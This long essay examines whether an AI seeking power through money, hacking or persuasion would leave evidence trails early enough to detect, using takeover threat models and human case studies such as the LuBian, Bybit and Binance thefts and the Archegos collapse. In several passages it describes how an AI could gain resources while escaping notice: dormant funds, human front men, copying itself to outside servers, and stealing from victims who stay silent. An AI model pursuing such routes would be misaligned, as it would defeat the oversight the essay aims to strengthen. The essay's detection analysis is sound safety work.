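# Evidence trails left by financial, cyber and persuasion routes to AI power

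## The claim of early warning and how to test it

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Many current AI systems work as agents, taking actions through software tools, often over many steps. They can send payments, log in to computers and write to people. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes on AI risk, lists seven techniques an AI might use to gain power. The first three are hacking, gaining money, and persuading or coercing people. The other four, which include developing new technology and building weapons, mostly require some money, access or human help first. That leaves three basic routes to power: financial (earning, trading or stealing money), cyber (gaining unauthorised access to computers) and persuasion (changing what people believe or do).

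An action's trail consists of the records and memories it leaves with others. If an agent sells programming work online and has clients pay into an account it controls, the bank records every payment and the clients have their invoices. If it finds a security hole in a company's servers and runs copies of itself there, the server logs record the activity and the company's computing bill goes up. If it writes to a lonely engineer for weeks and persuades him to rent servers in his own name, the hosting firm has a contract, the mail provider has the messages, and the engineer remembers the conversation.

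Real cases often mix the routes. In March 2022, thieves took $624 million from Ronin Network, a cryptocurrency platform, and 80,000 Hours notes that nobody noticed for six days. The method was a break-in and the gain was money. The transfers also sat, for all of those six days, on a public ledger: a blockchain's permanent list of transactions, which anyone can read but which shows addresses instead of people's names. (A ledger in the ordinary sense is any running list of transactions, such as a bank's, and outsiders usually cannot see it.)

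### Why an AI might want money, access or allies

An AI may seek power without valuing it for its own sake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain. Simply being good at this job gives the system reason to secure backup suppliers in case a delivery fails, to secure dedicated computers so it can respond faster, and to avoid a shutdown in a critical week, which would stop it from doing its job. Such aims are usually called convergent instrumental goals, meaning goals that serve as means to many different ends. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes accumulating power and resources as one of them.

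Researchers can prove less of this than the literature sometimes implies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) derives a limited result about an agent with a fixed objective and a set of feasible plans. If the set grows without any loss to the agent, so that every old plan stays available at its old value, the best expected outcome the agent can reach cannot get worse, because the agent can ignore the new plans. Acquiring resources in practice does not meet this condition, because it takes time, changes the environment, and may provoke responses that make the resources worth less than they looked. The paper concludes only that resources can have instrumental value for some objectives in some environments.

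An AI has a further reason to want money that has no close human parallel. It could rent computing power to run more copies of itself. Holden Karnofsky gives illustrative figures in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so on his assumptions the computing power that trained the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Those copies could earn money, rent more hardware and multiply again. His argument assumes only human-level skills.

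### The claim at its strongest

The hopeful claim is that an AI seeking power would be detectable early, because it would have to accumulate resources before it became dangerous, and people could see it doing so. The supporting arguments come from several writers, who were mostly addressing different questions.

*A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to stories in which an AI builds decisive weapons within months. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten to build and fit out. New technology needs precision factories, particular raw materials, repeated testing, and know-how that people gain only through practice. According to the post, even a very capable AI would probably need years to build something like a functioning nanofactory, and secrecy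 would make this harder because the work would involve specialised equipment and people.

Another argument is that the AI would depend on others. Every purchase, loan or job has a counterparty, the other side of the deal, which keeps its own record. The AI cannot remove that record by deleting or altering its own files. Counterparties and governments can also act on what they see. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* points out that authorities can freeze assets and block transfers, and that an AI with a human front man would depend on him for the loyalty of his followers.

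*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 practitioners from AI security, open-source investigation and related fields, and lists 12 traces that an AI outside human control might leave. The interviewees' most trusted lead was network traffic to the companies that run large models. The most capable agents need powerful hardware for each step of their reasoning, and a few cloud providers supply most of that hardware, so the traffic has few possible destinations.

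Together, these points make a better argument than any of them does alone. An AI that needs a great deal must deal with many parties over a long period, and each dealing leaves a record with someone else. The people watching for the AI need to notice only one of these dealings. Gradual accumulation could work against the AI even if nobody detects it. A commenter on the forum copy of the 80,000 Hours article argues that it leaves time for other AIs with different goals to appear, and that these would be the first AI's most serious rivals.

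The claim also appears in policy work. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) judge that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually and write that "early detection enables timely intervention". They borrow a method from intelligence agencies that separates indicators (behaviours that in theory would signal trouble) from indications (documented evidence that the behaviour is occurring). Unauthorised resource acquisition is one of their seven indicators. Their scale of warning levels runs from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, where control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work.

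The scale reflects only indications that somebody has found and documented. An AI that was accumulating money unnoticed would leave the reading at 0, the same as an AI that was doing nothing wrong. The claim of early warning therefore depends on how closely the documented evidence follows what AIs are doing.

The argument from time is also stronger for some routes than others. Fighter jets and aircraft carriers are slow to build because they are physical. Money and computer access don't take comparable time to produce, and Bollinger and colleagues think an AI agent could complete a round of resource acquisition in hours, where a human campaign takes weeks or months. If both claims are right, the slow and conspicuous stage comes late. It may still come before the AI is dangerous, which matters most, but the AI would already have funds and helpers by then.

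*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that experts disagree on whether people are likely to detect misaligned AI before it is in control. Part of the dispute is about concealment. Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that an AI could wait while it accumulates power. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* replies, in effect, that hiding makes that harder.

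### Karnofsky on warning signs

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky responds to the common objection that people will see warning signs of an AI takeover and "nip it in the bud". He guesses that there will be some warning signs but doubts that they will be enough. He compares a takeover to civil wars and revolutions, which also have warning signs, but in which people quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance to coordinate and win. Before then, people who mean to revolt mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks.

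The essay's appendix describes how AIs that wanted somewhere safe to operate could recruit human allies, tell them how to make money, and ask them to rent servers and buy property. Since the property would officially belong to humans, authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger and respond. Karnofsky thinks outsiders might still see plainly that the AIs there were seeking autonomy and gathering resources, while the scale and nature of the threat stayed ambiguous. This scenario would leave a trail of leases, bank transfers and company filings, but nobody could establish what it meant until late.

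A later Cold Takes piece, *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, describes much more obvious signs. In its scenario, an AI steals a huge sum from a bank after other AIs switch off the bank's security system. A new AI-rights party takes over a small country, and many people suspect that AIs have bribed or manipulated the party's members. Some companies own vast numbers of servers and robot-run factories, and nobody is sure what they are for. People around the world call for a halt, while others dismiss the incidents as anomalies or insist that their own country must keep ahead. By the time anyone has noticed and diagnosed one incident, developers have greatly improved the AI behind it.

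This is a story, and Karnofsky presents it as one; he writes in the same piece that his argument for worrying about misaligned AI is not "anywhere near watertight". The civil-war comparison is also weaker than it looks, because governments break up many conspiracies before any fighting starts, and the comparison doesn't show how often. Karnofsky does show that "there will be warning signs" does not imply "people will stop it in time". The claim of early warning depends on both, and on several steps between them.

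### Five steps from an action to a warning

For an action to produce a useful warning, five things have to happen:

1. The action leaves a trace.
2. The trace survives until someone could look at it.
3. Someone looks at it and sees that something is wrong.
4. That person, or someone they tell, attributes the action to the right actor.
5. All of this happens while there is still time to respond.

Leaving a record is separate from keeping it, because many records do not last. Firms delete old logs to save storage, and an intruder with enough privileges can erase or alter them. A public ledger is far more durable because many independent computers hold copies, and nobody can quietly edit them all.

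Good records are most easily wasted when nobody reads them in time. Bollinger and colleagues describe a test in which researchers had an AI agent develop an app and publish it in Apple's App Store. At one point the agent invented a phone number instead of asking its operators for the real one. The logs recorded this, but nobody noticed until the researchers analysed them afterwards. Outsiders also lack access to many of the most telling traces, such as a company's internal records of how its models behave. In the list of 12 traces, unexpected connections or copying across infrastructure has high value for detection, but low feasibility for anyone without a regulator's access.

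People can also see a trace and fail to understand it. The online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the case of OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers down to the wreck of the Titanic. Critics said the carbon-fibre hull of its submersible would fail, and the company answered that it had sensors to monitor the hull. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, told management that monitoring alone was not enough, because a catastrophic failure could happen in milliseconds. The company fired him. On 15 July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the instruments recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate recognised this as an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded on 18 June 2023, killing everyone aboard. The supplement argues that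 AI is in a similar position, because no theory yet exists that would tell people which readings are dangerous.

Attribution means establishing who, or which AI system, was behind an action. When an AI is suspected, investigators must also establish whether a person was directing it. Bollinger and colleagues observe that an AI has no ideology or circle of associates to trace. It does have a lineage, which consists of the laboratory that built it, its training and the setting in which it first ran. Investigators can follow that lineage early on, but the connection weakens as the AI moves to its own infrastructure.

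The last step depends on the detection lag, the time from the first relevant action until someone able to respond recognises it. Security firms publish a related figure for intrusions, called dwell time. For Ronin the lag was at least six days counting from the theft, and somewhat longer counting from the break-in, which must have come first. Whether a lag is too long depends on what the actor can do in that time. Bollinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent inside an AI laboratory spends several weeks making plausible requests for extra computing power and sending copies of itself to outside servers. Researchers notice the unusual consumption and try to isolate the system, but by then several copies are running elsewhere.

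The chance of a useful warning is the product of the five probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(warning) = P(left) × P(kept | left) × P(read | left, kept) × P(attributed | left, kept, read) × P(in time | all four)

The conditions matter because the steps tend to occur together. A company that protects its logs probably also reads them, so estimating the five chances separately and multiplying them would give the wrong answer.

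The numbers in this example are all invented and only illustrate how the multiplication works. The example compares a permanent public ledger that few people examine with logs that a security team watches but an intruder could erase.

| Step | Public ledger, few readers | Erasable logs, watched |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.9 |
| Kept | 1 | 0.6 |
| Read | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Attributed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In time | 0.5 | 0.7 |
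| Chance of a useful warning | 1.25% | about 7.6% |

Permanence alone does not make an action observable. The ledger scores perfectly on the two steps that concern the record itself, but it gives about a sixth as much warning as the logs because there is only a 5% chance that anyone reads the relevant entry. The probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, so the result cannot exceed 5% however much the other steps improve. To match the logs, the ledger's chance of being read would have to rise to about 30%.

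The estimates so far cover a single action, but the strongest version of the claim was about many. Suppose the AI takes 20 actions, each with an independent chance of producing a warning. If that chance is 1.25%, the chance of at least one warning is about 22%. If it is 7.6%, the chance is about 79%. This supports the claim, because modest chances can add up to a likely discovery, but the result depends heavily on the chances being independent. If the ledger goes unread because nobody has the job of reading it, more entries add little chance of discovery, and the overall chance stays close to 1.25%. Much of the disagreement about early warning is over whether an AI's many dealings give many separate chances of discovery or would all be missed for the same reason.

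The formula ignores false alarms, although a team that investigates every oddity will soon have no time for the one that matters. It also leaves out what people do after they recognize a warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the supplement, says that even a large and fairly unambiguous warning might meet a minimal response, or one that backfires.

### Why human cases, and what no case can show

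In June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues wrote that their methods had not been validated against real incidents of lost control, because there were no confirmed ones. They based the methods on experience with human adversaries instead. Cases involving AI agents are still few and recent, but people have long moved money under other names, hidden in computer networks and invented identities, and investigators have documented many of these cases.

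Some lessons from those cases apply to AI almost unchanged. A blockchain records a transfer and a server logs a login in the same way whether a person or a program is responsible. So a human theft is good evidence about which traces a route leaves and how long they last. It is weaker evidence about attribution, since investigators of human crimes rely on motives and associates that an AI lacks. It may also mislead about timing, because a lag of several months might be tolerable with an intruder working at human pace but far too long with an agent that can acquire resources in hours and copy itself.

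Only discovered cases can be studied, whether they involve humans or AI. Karnofsky's Cold Takes piece calls the underlying difficulty the Lance Armstrong problem. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times in a row and seemed unusually clean while officials caught and disqualified many of his competitors for doping. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had used performance-enhancing drugs over the course of his career. A list of known dopers compiled before then would have included his rivals but left out the most successful doper.

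A collection of documented cases has the same flaw, because every case in it has already passed the reading step. The collection can show what gave an actor away and how long that took, but not what share of actors are never found. Its average lag is also too short, because it leaves out operations that are still hidden. Incident counts likewise include only what people notice, so they depend on how many people are looking and how well the AIs hide, as well as on how the AIs behave, and the count alone cannot separate these. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank whose work Bollinger and colleagues describe, searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with chatbots and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, with 4.9 times as many in the last month as in the first. In Karnofsky's story, the company's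 chart of incidents falls steeply, and an optimist takes this as proof of safety when the AIs may only have become better at not getting caught.

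## Two cryptocurrency thefts on public ledgers: LuBian and Bybit

The LuBian theft closely resembles the invented example of a permanent ledger that hardly anyone reads. On 28 December 2020, someone emptied most of the addresses of LuBian, a Chinese bitcoin business, and took 127,426 bitcoin, then worth $3.5 billion. The transfers were on a public ledger from the start, but the outside world didn't learn of the theft until the blockchain analysis firm Arkham (2025) reported it on 2 August 2025. DL News' *Arkham links $3.5bn Bitcoin theft to quiet exit of Chinese mining giant* compares the loss with the $1.5 billion that thieves took in February 2025 from Bybit, an exchange where customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrencies. Bybit noticed its loss at once, and within days the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

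### What a blockchain leaves out

A blockchain entry records the amount sent, the sending and receiving addresses, and the time. An address is a string of letters and digits. Whoever holds its private key, which works like a password, can send the coins to another address. The key can be reconstructed from a seed phrase, a series of apparently random words. Owners keep their keys in software called a wallet, which an exchange can run for them (a hosted wallet) or they can run themselves (an unhosted wallet).

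These definitions come from the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025), the court filing in which the United States claims the LuBian coins. ("In rem" means that the suit is against the property and not against a person.)

The ledger doesn't record names or changes of control. If an owner shares a seed phrase or a thief copies it, two people can spend the coins, but nothing appears on the blockchain until one of them does. The ledger therefore gives a complete history of where coins have been but no direct evidence of who could have moved them at any given moment, which became important in the LuBian case.

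### From an address to a person

Analysts begin by working out which addresses belong to the same owner. A bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses at once and needs the private key of each one. Addresses that pay jointly therefore probably have the same owner, and analysts group them as a cluster. The FBI used this method to tie four addresses, which together held about 23,738 bitcoin, to LuBian. One of them had the note "Lubian.com" on the blockchain, and the other three had spent coins jointly with it. The method can wrongly group separate owners, who sometimes combine their payments on purpose, and it doesn't help with addresses that never pay together.

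Analysts also look at where the money in a cluster came from. LuBian was a mining operation, whose computers verified bitcoin transactions and earned new coins as a reward. According to the complaint, newly mined coins make up more than 80 to 90% of the funds at most such operations, but they made up only 30% at LuBian's addresses. Prosecutors take this as a sign that someone was mixing in money from other sources. The FBI also found that the timing and size of some transfers from an exchange closely matched transfers from a mining pool (a group of miners who combine their computers), and concluded that the match was deliberate. These inferences are reasonable, but they are weaker evidence than a shared key because an odd funding pattern shows that a business is unusual without showing why.

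Investigators have to get a legal name from outside the ledger, usually from an exchange or a bank that checked the customer's identity when the account was opened. Once coins reach an exchange, investigators can use a court order to find out whose account received them, and sometimes to seize the coins. For example, one Justice Department affidavit supports a claim to bitcoin and other cryptocurrency that came out of a single account at Binance, the world's largest exchange, in October 2024. The affidavit identifies the account by its Binance user number.

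This works only if the exchange responds to legal process. Much of the money that reached the LuBian coins' 25 addresses had passed through an exchange in China that does not respond to legal process from US law enforcement. Prosecutors allege that executives of the group behind the coins knew about and discussed the lack of cooperation between the two countries. Some of the money was also traced to what the Justice Department calls unnamed services, which are groups of addresses that behave like an exchange but that analysts cannot connect to any known company. The FBI sorted the 25 addresses into 13 clusters, two of which received most of their funds from such services. Those two held about 8,700 bitcoin, or 7% of the total. Although the ledger was complete for these coins too, the analysts could not tell whose money it had been.

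A bank may have a customer's name on file and still not act on it. In January 2019 the director of a company, FTI, told a US bank that he expected deposits of about $2 million a month and that the money came from personal wealth. In February FTI's account took in about $28 million. He gave the bank the same estimate for a second company, which deposited about $22.5 million in a single month a year later. Prosecutors now allege that both companies were laundering money. The bank, which had both the estimates and the account statements on file, later gave up its charter and settled with US regulators over alleged failures to monitor transactions.

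### How the LuBian theft came to light

In May 2020 LuBian controlled almost 6% of the computing power on the Bitcoin network. Arkham reconstructed the theft from the blockchain and found that more than 90% of LuBian's bitcoin left its addresses on 28 December 2020. (*Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin giữa ông trùm Chen Zhi và chính phủ*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress, gives the date as 29 December and says the coins were gone within two hours.) On 29 December the thief took about $6 million more from another LuBian address. On 31 December LuBian moved its remaining 11,886 bitcoin into recovery wallets.

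LuBian then sent messages to every one of the thief's addresses asking for the money back, using the short text that a bitcoin transaction can carry. It sent them in 1,516 transactions, which cost 1.4 bitcoin in total, or about $38,000 at the price on the day of the theft. Arkham cites this expense as part of its case that the messages were genuine. It suspects that LuBian had generated its private keys by a weak method, so that an attacker could find them by trial and error. If so, a second attacker could have found the same keys and posed as LuBian, but an impostor would have had little reason to spend that much.

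The evidence of a theft was therefore fairly plain. A large business had lost nearly everything in a day, rescued the remainder three days later, and publicly posted well over a thousand pleas. LuBian disappeared in February 2021, according to The Rage. The disappearance of such a large pool was bound to be noticed, but mining businesses close for many reasons. Analysts could have connected these facts for more than four years before Arkham first published the connection.

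The detection lag depends on who was doing the detecting. LuBian evidently knew by 31 December, three days after the theft. The public found out four years and seven months after the theft, in August 2025. It is not publicly known when any country's police or intelligence services first knew, and it could have been much earlier than that.

Arkham notes that neither LuBian nor the thief ever publicly acknowledged the theft. If US prosecutors are right about where the coins came from, their owner had a strong motive to avoid the police. In an ordinary theft, the victim is the most likely to read the ledger and tell others, but here the victim contacted only the thief. An AI that stole from people with something to hide would also benefit from their silence.

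The thief left the coins where they were from late 2020 until mid-2024. This removed another chance of discovery, because no exchange received the coins and had reason to ask who owned them. It also meant that the thief bought nothing with them during that time. Their value had more than quadrupled, to about $14.5 billion, by the time of Arkham's report.

### The coins turn up in American hands

On 14 October 2025, ten weeks after Arkham's report, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced that the United States had 127,271 bitcoin in its custody, worth about $15 billion. The Justice Department's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds* calls the action to forfeit them the largest in the department's history. Arkham had counted 127,426 stolen coins, 155 more, and later reporting treats the two sets of coins as the same.

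The prosecutors say the coins belonged to Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. They allege that he ran compounds where trafficked workers were forced to commit online investment fraud, and that he laundered the profits partly through LuBian. Chen denies all the charges. The link to him relies heavily on evidence that was never on a blockchain. Prosecutors write that he personally kept records of the 25 addresses and their seed phrases, along with a chart tracing some of the coins from a mining operation through many addresses into one. The complaint sets out specific transfers between 2018 and 2020 for about 61,230 of the coins, nearly half of the total.

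The account stops at December 2020. After that, the complaint states only that all the coins went to "multiple additional addresses" and that the government now has them, without explaining how it got them. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists also found no explanation in the other government filings it reviewed for *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure*.

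The coins began moving to new wallets in June 2024, according to the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic, which Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) cites. An analyst told ICIJ that they have stayed there since. The ledger cannot show whether the US government made that move itself or obtained the keys later without moving any coins. In August 2025, Arkham still listed the holder as an unidentified hacker, and it could not have determined from the ledger whether that label was out of date.

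Ari Redbord of the analysis firm TRM Labs told Bloomberg Government that it is still unclear whether the 2020 event was a hack, an internal theft or a government operation. In November 2025, a Chinese state cybersecurity agency claimed that the event was probably a state-level operation led by the United States. Others have speculated that a well-meaning hacker took the coins and passed them on. A Justice Department spokesperson said the United States took "legitimate law enforcement actions" against Chen, and the prosecutors' office declined to explain the seizure.

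The United States' possession of the coins in 2025 is weak evidence about who took them in 2020, because police also recover stolen property from thieves. Its silence about how it got them is weak evidence too because, as former prosecutors point out, the government would want to protect its methods either way. China's agency speaks for a rival government and may not be impartial. Who emptied LuBian's addresses is still an open question nearly six years later.

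Ownership of the coins is also disputed. On 10 March 2026 Chen's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case and to make the government say how it got the bitcoin. Prosecutors replied that Chen has no standing to ask. In June the government asked the judge to order Chen and Prince Group to answer written questions, according to MLex's *US asks judge to order Prince Group, founder to respond* (2026).

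The ledger also supports an argument for the defence. Some of the frauds that prosecutors describe in most detail took place in 2021 and 2022, after the coins had stopped moving, so the coins cannot include the proceeds of those frauds. ICIJ also confirmed that one photograph in the indictment, which prosecutors presented as evidence of Prince Group's violence, had appeared on a Mongolian website in 2020 in a light-hearted story about a man stuck in a lawn chair. The photograph does not affect the blockchain tracing, but it is a reason to test the rest of the evidence in court.

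Other claimants, who lost money to online scams, would have to show that their own payments ended up in these coins. The Justice Department has rejected many of their claims, in some cases because they offered no specific evidence of such a link. One of their lawyers, Daniel Thornburgh, spent a week in Cambodia interviewing dozens of former scam workers and found almost nothing to connect his clients to the hoard. Families of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001 also want the coins, arguing that LuBian was an arm of the Iranian state. Protos' *9/11 victims claim bitcoins seized from Chinese-Iranian mining pool* reports that one group of families holds court judgments against Iran for more than $671 million. Prosecutors respond that the coins have only a very tenuous connection to any Iranian entity. By March 2026, a fall in the price of bitcoin had reduced the hoard's value to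 about $9 billion.

### Bybit and the value of an alarm

Both thefts were on the ledger from the first minute, but Bybit, unlike LuBian, raised the alarm while the money was still moving. An exchange owes its customers the coins they have deposited, so a large loss quickly affects many people who have good reason to complain. Bybit also did business openly and could go to the police.

The Bybit theft was large even by the standards of North Korean hacking. The research firm Chainalysis estimates that hackers affiliated with North Korea stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. If the FBI is right that North Korea carried out the Bybit theft, that theft accounts for about three quarters of the total.

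Investigators attributed the Bybit theft remarkably quickly, within days, but attribution does not bring the money back. Tracing stolen funds, naming who holds them and stopping them from moving are separate steps that need not happen in that order. In the LuBian case, the United States has the coins and alleges that a particular man originally owned them, but after years nobody has publicly named the thief. In the Bybit case, investigators could follow the funds almost from the beginning, but a US court cannot reach the culprit they named in North Korea, and someone still had to intercept the coins.

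### Stopping the money

A newer and larger theft shows most clearly what it takes to stop stolen funds. On 29 October 2026, hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, which is now the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Arkham had previously described the LuBian theft as the largest. The FBI attributes the Binance theft to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. North Korea denies responsibility for the cryptocurrency thefts attributed to it.

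Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack* (2026) reports that, by Elliptic's count, the hackers used more than 20,000 wallets and made at least 65,000 transactions within a week to obscure where the money came from. In the immediate aftermath of the theft, Tether and Circle froze $2.7 billion of it, or about 43%. Both companies issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows that of the dollar, and an issuer can block its own coins at a given address. Bitcoin has no issuer, so a company like Tether could not have frozen the 127,000 bitcoin taken in the LuBian theft, even if it had learned of the theft on the first day. Only the holder of the keys could move those coins.

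Speed mattered a great deal. A Justice Department official said that his division and its partners had frozen assets "before they got beyond law enforcement reach". Soon after the theft, the FBI and two other agencies issued an alert urging cryptocurrency companies to block transactions involving the hackers' addresses. Such an alert is useful only while the thieves still need those companies. If LuBian had reported its loss in 2020, exchanges could have watched for its coins in the same way, but they would have found nothing during the three and a half years when the coins did not move.

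A freeze also stops the coins from moving without deciding who owns them. On 12 November the Justice Department announced that it had court authorisation to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money, about 19% of what the hackers took. The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) explains that the next stage is normally a forfeiture claim, after which a judge decides who has a legitimate right to the funds. The government filed a claim for over $1.1 billion on 23 November, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). In mid-November, two weeks after the theft, some $3.6 billion, or 57% of the total, remained unfrozen, even though people had noticed, publicised and attributed the theft about as quickly as anyone could hope. Investigators were still pursuing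 that money. Binance had by then replaced its customers' losses out of its own profits and emergency funds.

Measuring the lag from the theft also makes the defenders look faster than they were. Binance has said that the operation took months and began when the hackers compromised one of its engineers through a fake job interview. From there they reached other employees who worked on its digital wallets. The evidence of that stage would have been in messages, on infected devices and in the engineer's memory. Someone reading every blockchain entry as it appeared would have seen no sign of trouble until the coins left.

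## Money held or earned in other people's names: Archegos and North Korean remote workers

Cryptocurrency thefts are a weak test of the argument from counterparties, because a blockchain records no names. Banks and employers are a better test, because they have to find out whom they are dealing with and can lose a lot of money if they get it wrong. Archegos Capital Management, a New York investment firm, built up positions worth more than $160 billion with about a dozen banks before it collapsed in March 2021. North Korean software developers took jobs at about 300 American companies between 2020 and 2023. Both left records with names on them, but the share registers listed Archegos's banks instead of Archegos, and the payrolls listed the Americans whose identities the workers were using.

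### Betting on shares that a bank owns

Archegos invested the personal fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. His earlier hedge fund pleaded guilty in 2012 after prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, accused it of trading on illegal tips. Fortune (2021) reports that the SEC banned him from managing money for clients, and that he opened Archegos as a family office, a firm that manages one family's wealth. Much of what the public knows about its growth comes from the SEC's *Complaint* (2022), a civil suit filed the year after the collapse. The complaint contains allegations, but a jury later convicted Hwang on criminal charges covering much of the same conduct.

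A fund that expects a share to rise can buy it or sign a total return swap, a contract under which a bank pays the fund any gain on the share and the fund pays the bank any loss. Suppose a fund has $10 million and wants the gains on a million shares priced at $50. Buying them would take $50 million. Under a swap, the fund deposits its $10 million with the bank as margin, which is security against losses, and the bank owes it any gains on the million shares. The bank doesn't want to bet on the price itself, so it buys a million shares and holds them while the swap lasts. If the price rises, its profit on the shares covers what it owes the fund. The bank makes its money from a fee.

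| Share price | Gain or loss on the bank's shares | Payment under the swap | What the fund has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | +$10 million | Bank pays fund $10 million | $20 million |
| $50 | None | None | $10 million |
| $45 | −$5 million | Fund pays bank $5 million | $5 million |
| $35 | −$15 million | Fund owes bank $15 million | Nothing, and it is $5 million short |

In this example, which leaves out the fee, a 20% rise doubles the fund's money and a 30% fall more than wipes it out. Banks try to avoid the outcome in the last row by making margin calls, demands for more cash as the price drops. If the fund cannot pay, the bank has to sell the shares at whatever price it can get and bear the remaining loss.

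The bank bought the shares, so it is the shareholder. Anyone who looks up the company's owners will find the bank's name but not the fund's.

US law requires an investor who holds more than 5% of a listed company's shares to disclose the holding publicly. According to the SEC, Archegos generally bought ordinary shares until it came close to 5% and then switched to swaps. Its chief risk officer, Scott Becker, circulated a daily report to keep its shareholdings from exceeding the threshold. As a family office, Archegos was also exempt from registering as an investment adviser. The SEC sued Archegos for fraud and market manipulation but did not allege that it broke the 5% rule, so keeping its name off the share registers may well have been lawful.

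Nobody had to report the swaps to a regulator at the time either. US rules have required reports of such swaps since 8 November 2021, about seven months after the collapse, according to CSFME, a research centre on financial markets. These reports would help only if someone added up one fund's swaps across all its banks and saw that the total was dangerous.

### What a dozen banks could see

Archegos grew extremely fast in its last year.

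| Date | Archegos's own capital | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2020 | $1.6 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 1 January 2021 | $7.7 billion | $54 billion |
| 22 March 2021 | over $36 billion | over $160 billion |

Much of the new capital was paper profit on shares whose prices Archegos was pushing up. When Archegos signed a swap, the bank bought the shares, which tended to raise their price. The higher price increased the value of Archegos's existing swaps, and Archegos could use the gain as margin for more swaps. By late March 2021 its exposure equalled more than 70% of the shares of GSX Techedu, a Chinese education company, and more than half of those of ViacomCBS, a US media company.

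Buying on this scale also left a public trace in share prices. ViacomCBS rose by about 150% in less than three months, and the SEC says no public information justified such a rise. But a price can rise for many reasons. Law360's *USA v. HWANG*, a timeline of the criminal case, records that Hwang's lawyer got a former Archegos trader to agree that an Oprah Winfrey interview had boosted the price at one point. The clearest evidence was a private text exchange in June 2020, in which an Archegos analyst asked Hwang whether that day's rise in ViacomCBS was a sign of strength, and Hwang replied, "It is a sign of me buying."

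Each bank could see the positions that Archegos held with it, but little or nothing of its positions elsewhere. When banks asked about those, Becker gave a stock answer he had learned from the finance chief, Patrick Halligan, that the largest position was 35% of the firm's capital. He gave one bank that figure in October 2020, when the two largest positions were 80% and 70% of capital. He and the head trader, William Tomita, told another bank that the largest was 30% when it was 98%.

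Staff at two banks noticed signs of Archegos's hidden position in GSX. Around December 2020, the risk division of a bank that had taken on Archegos a month earlier saw that GSX's top disclosed shareholders included other banks that deal in swaps. It asked Tomita whether Archegos's swaps were the reason. On 18 February 2021, an employee of a second bank noticed the same pattern and worried that Archegos might control almost 20% of GSX, when the true figure was about 59%. Tomita told both banks that the swaps must belong to other investors. The second bank then let Archegos add to its GSX position.

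These employees had worked out from public filings that the banks on the register were probably standing in for someone else. They were right, but they failed to identify who it was because their only way to find out was to ask the client.

The dozen banks that dealt with Archegos all asked the same few people much the same question, and they had little means of checking the answer. Their chances of discovering the deception were therefore far from independent, and one prepared lie could mislead most of them. The SEC lists six banks that received the false 35% figure.

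The banks still limited how much exposure Archegos could have to each company, and by the second half of 2020 it was reaching those limits. The SEC says Archegos staff understood that the banks would probably refuse to raise them if Archegos told the truth or declined to answer. It could keep growing only by lying, and investigators later read some of the lies in emails and chat messages. A fund content with less could have stayed within the limits without lying.

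### The collapse and the sentences

A fall in ViacomCBS's share price exposed Archegos before any regulator or bank did. After the market closed on Monday 22 March 2021, ViacomCBS announced it would sell $3 billion of new shares, and its share price dropped by about 10% the next day. Archegos took on another $2.6 billion of positions to prop up prices, which helped exhaust its cash. Its capital fell from $36.2 billion to $32.7 billion on Tuesday, $16.9 billion on Wednesday and $9.2 billion on Thursday.

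On Wednesday afternoon one bank wired Archegos $248 million after Becker claimed that the firm had $9 billion in cash, when it had almost none. That evening Archegos began telling its banks that it could not meet the $10.7 billion of margin calls it expected the next day. On Thursday evening it held a call with its largest banks to try to prevent a rush to sell. The talks failed, and the banks sold the shares they held against the swaps.

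Hetzner (2021) puts the banks' combined losses at $10 billion. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion of that, and Nomura lost nearly $3 billion.

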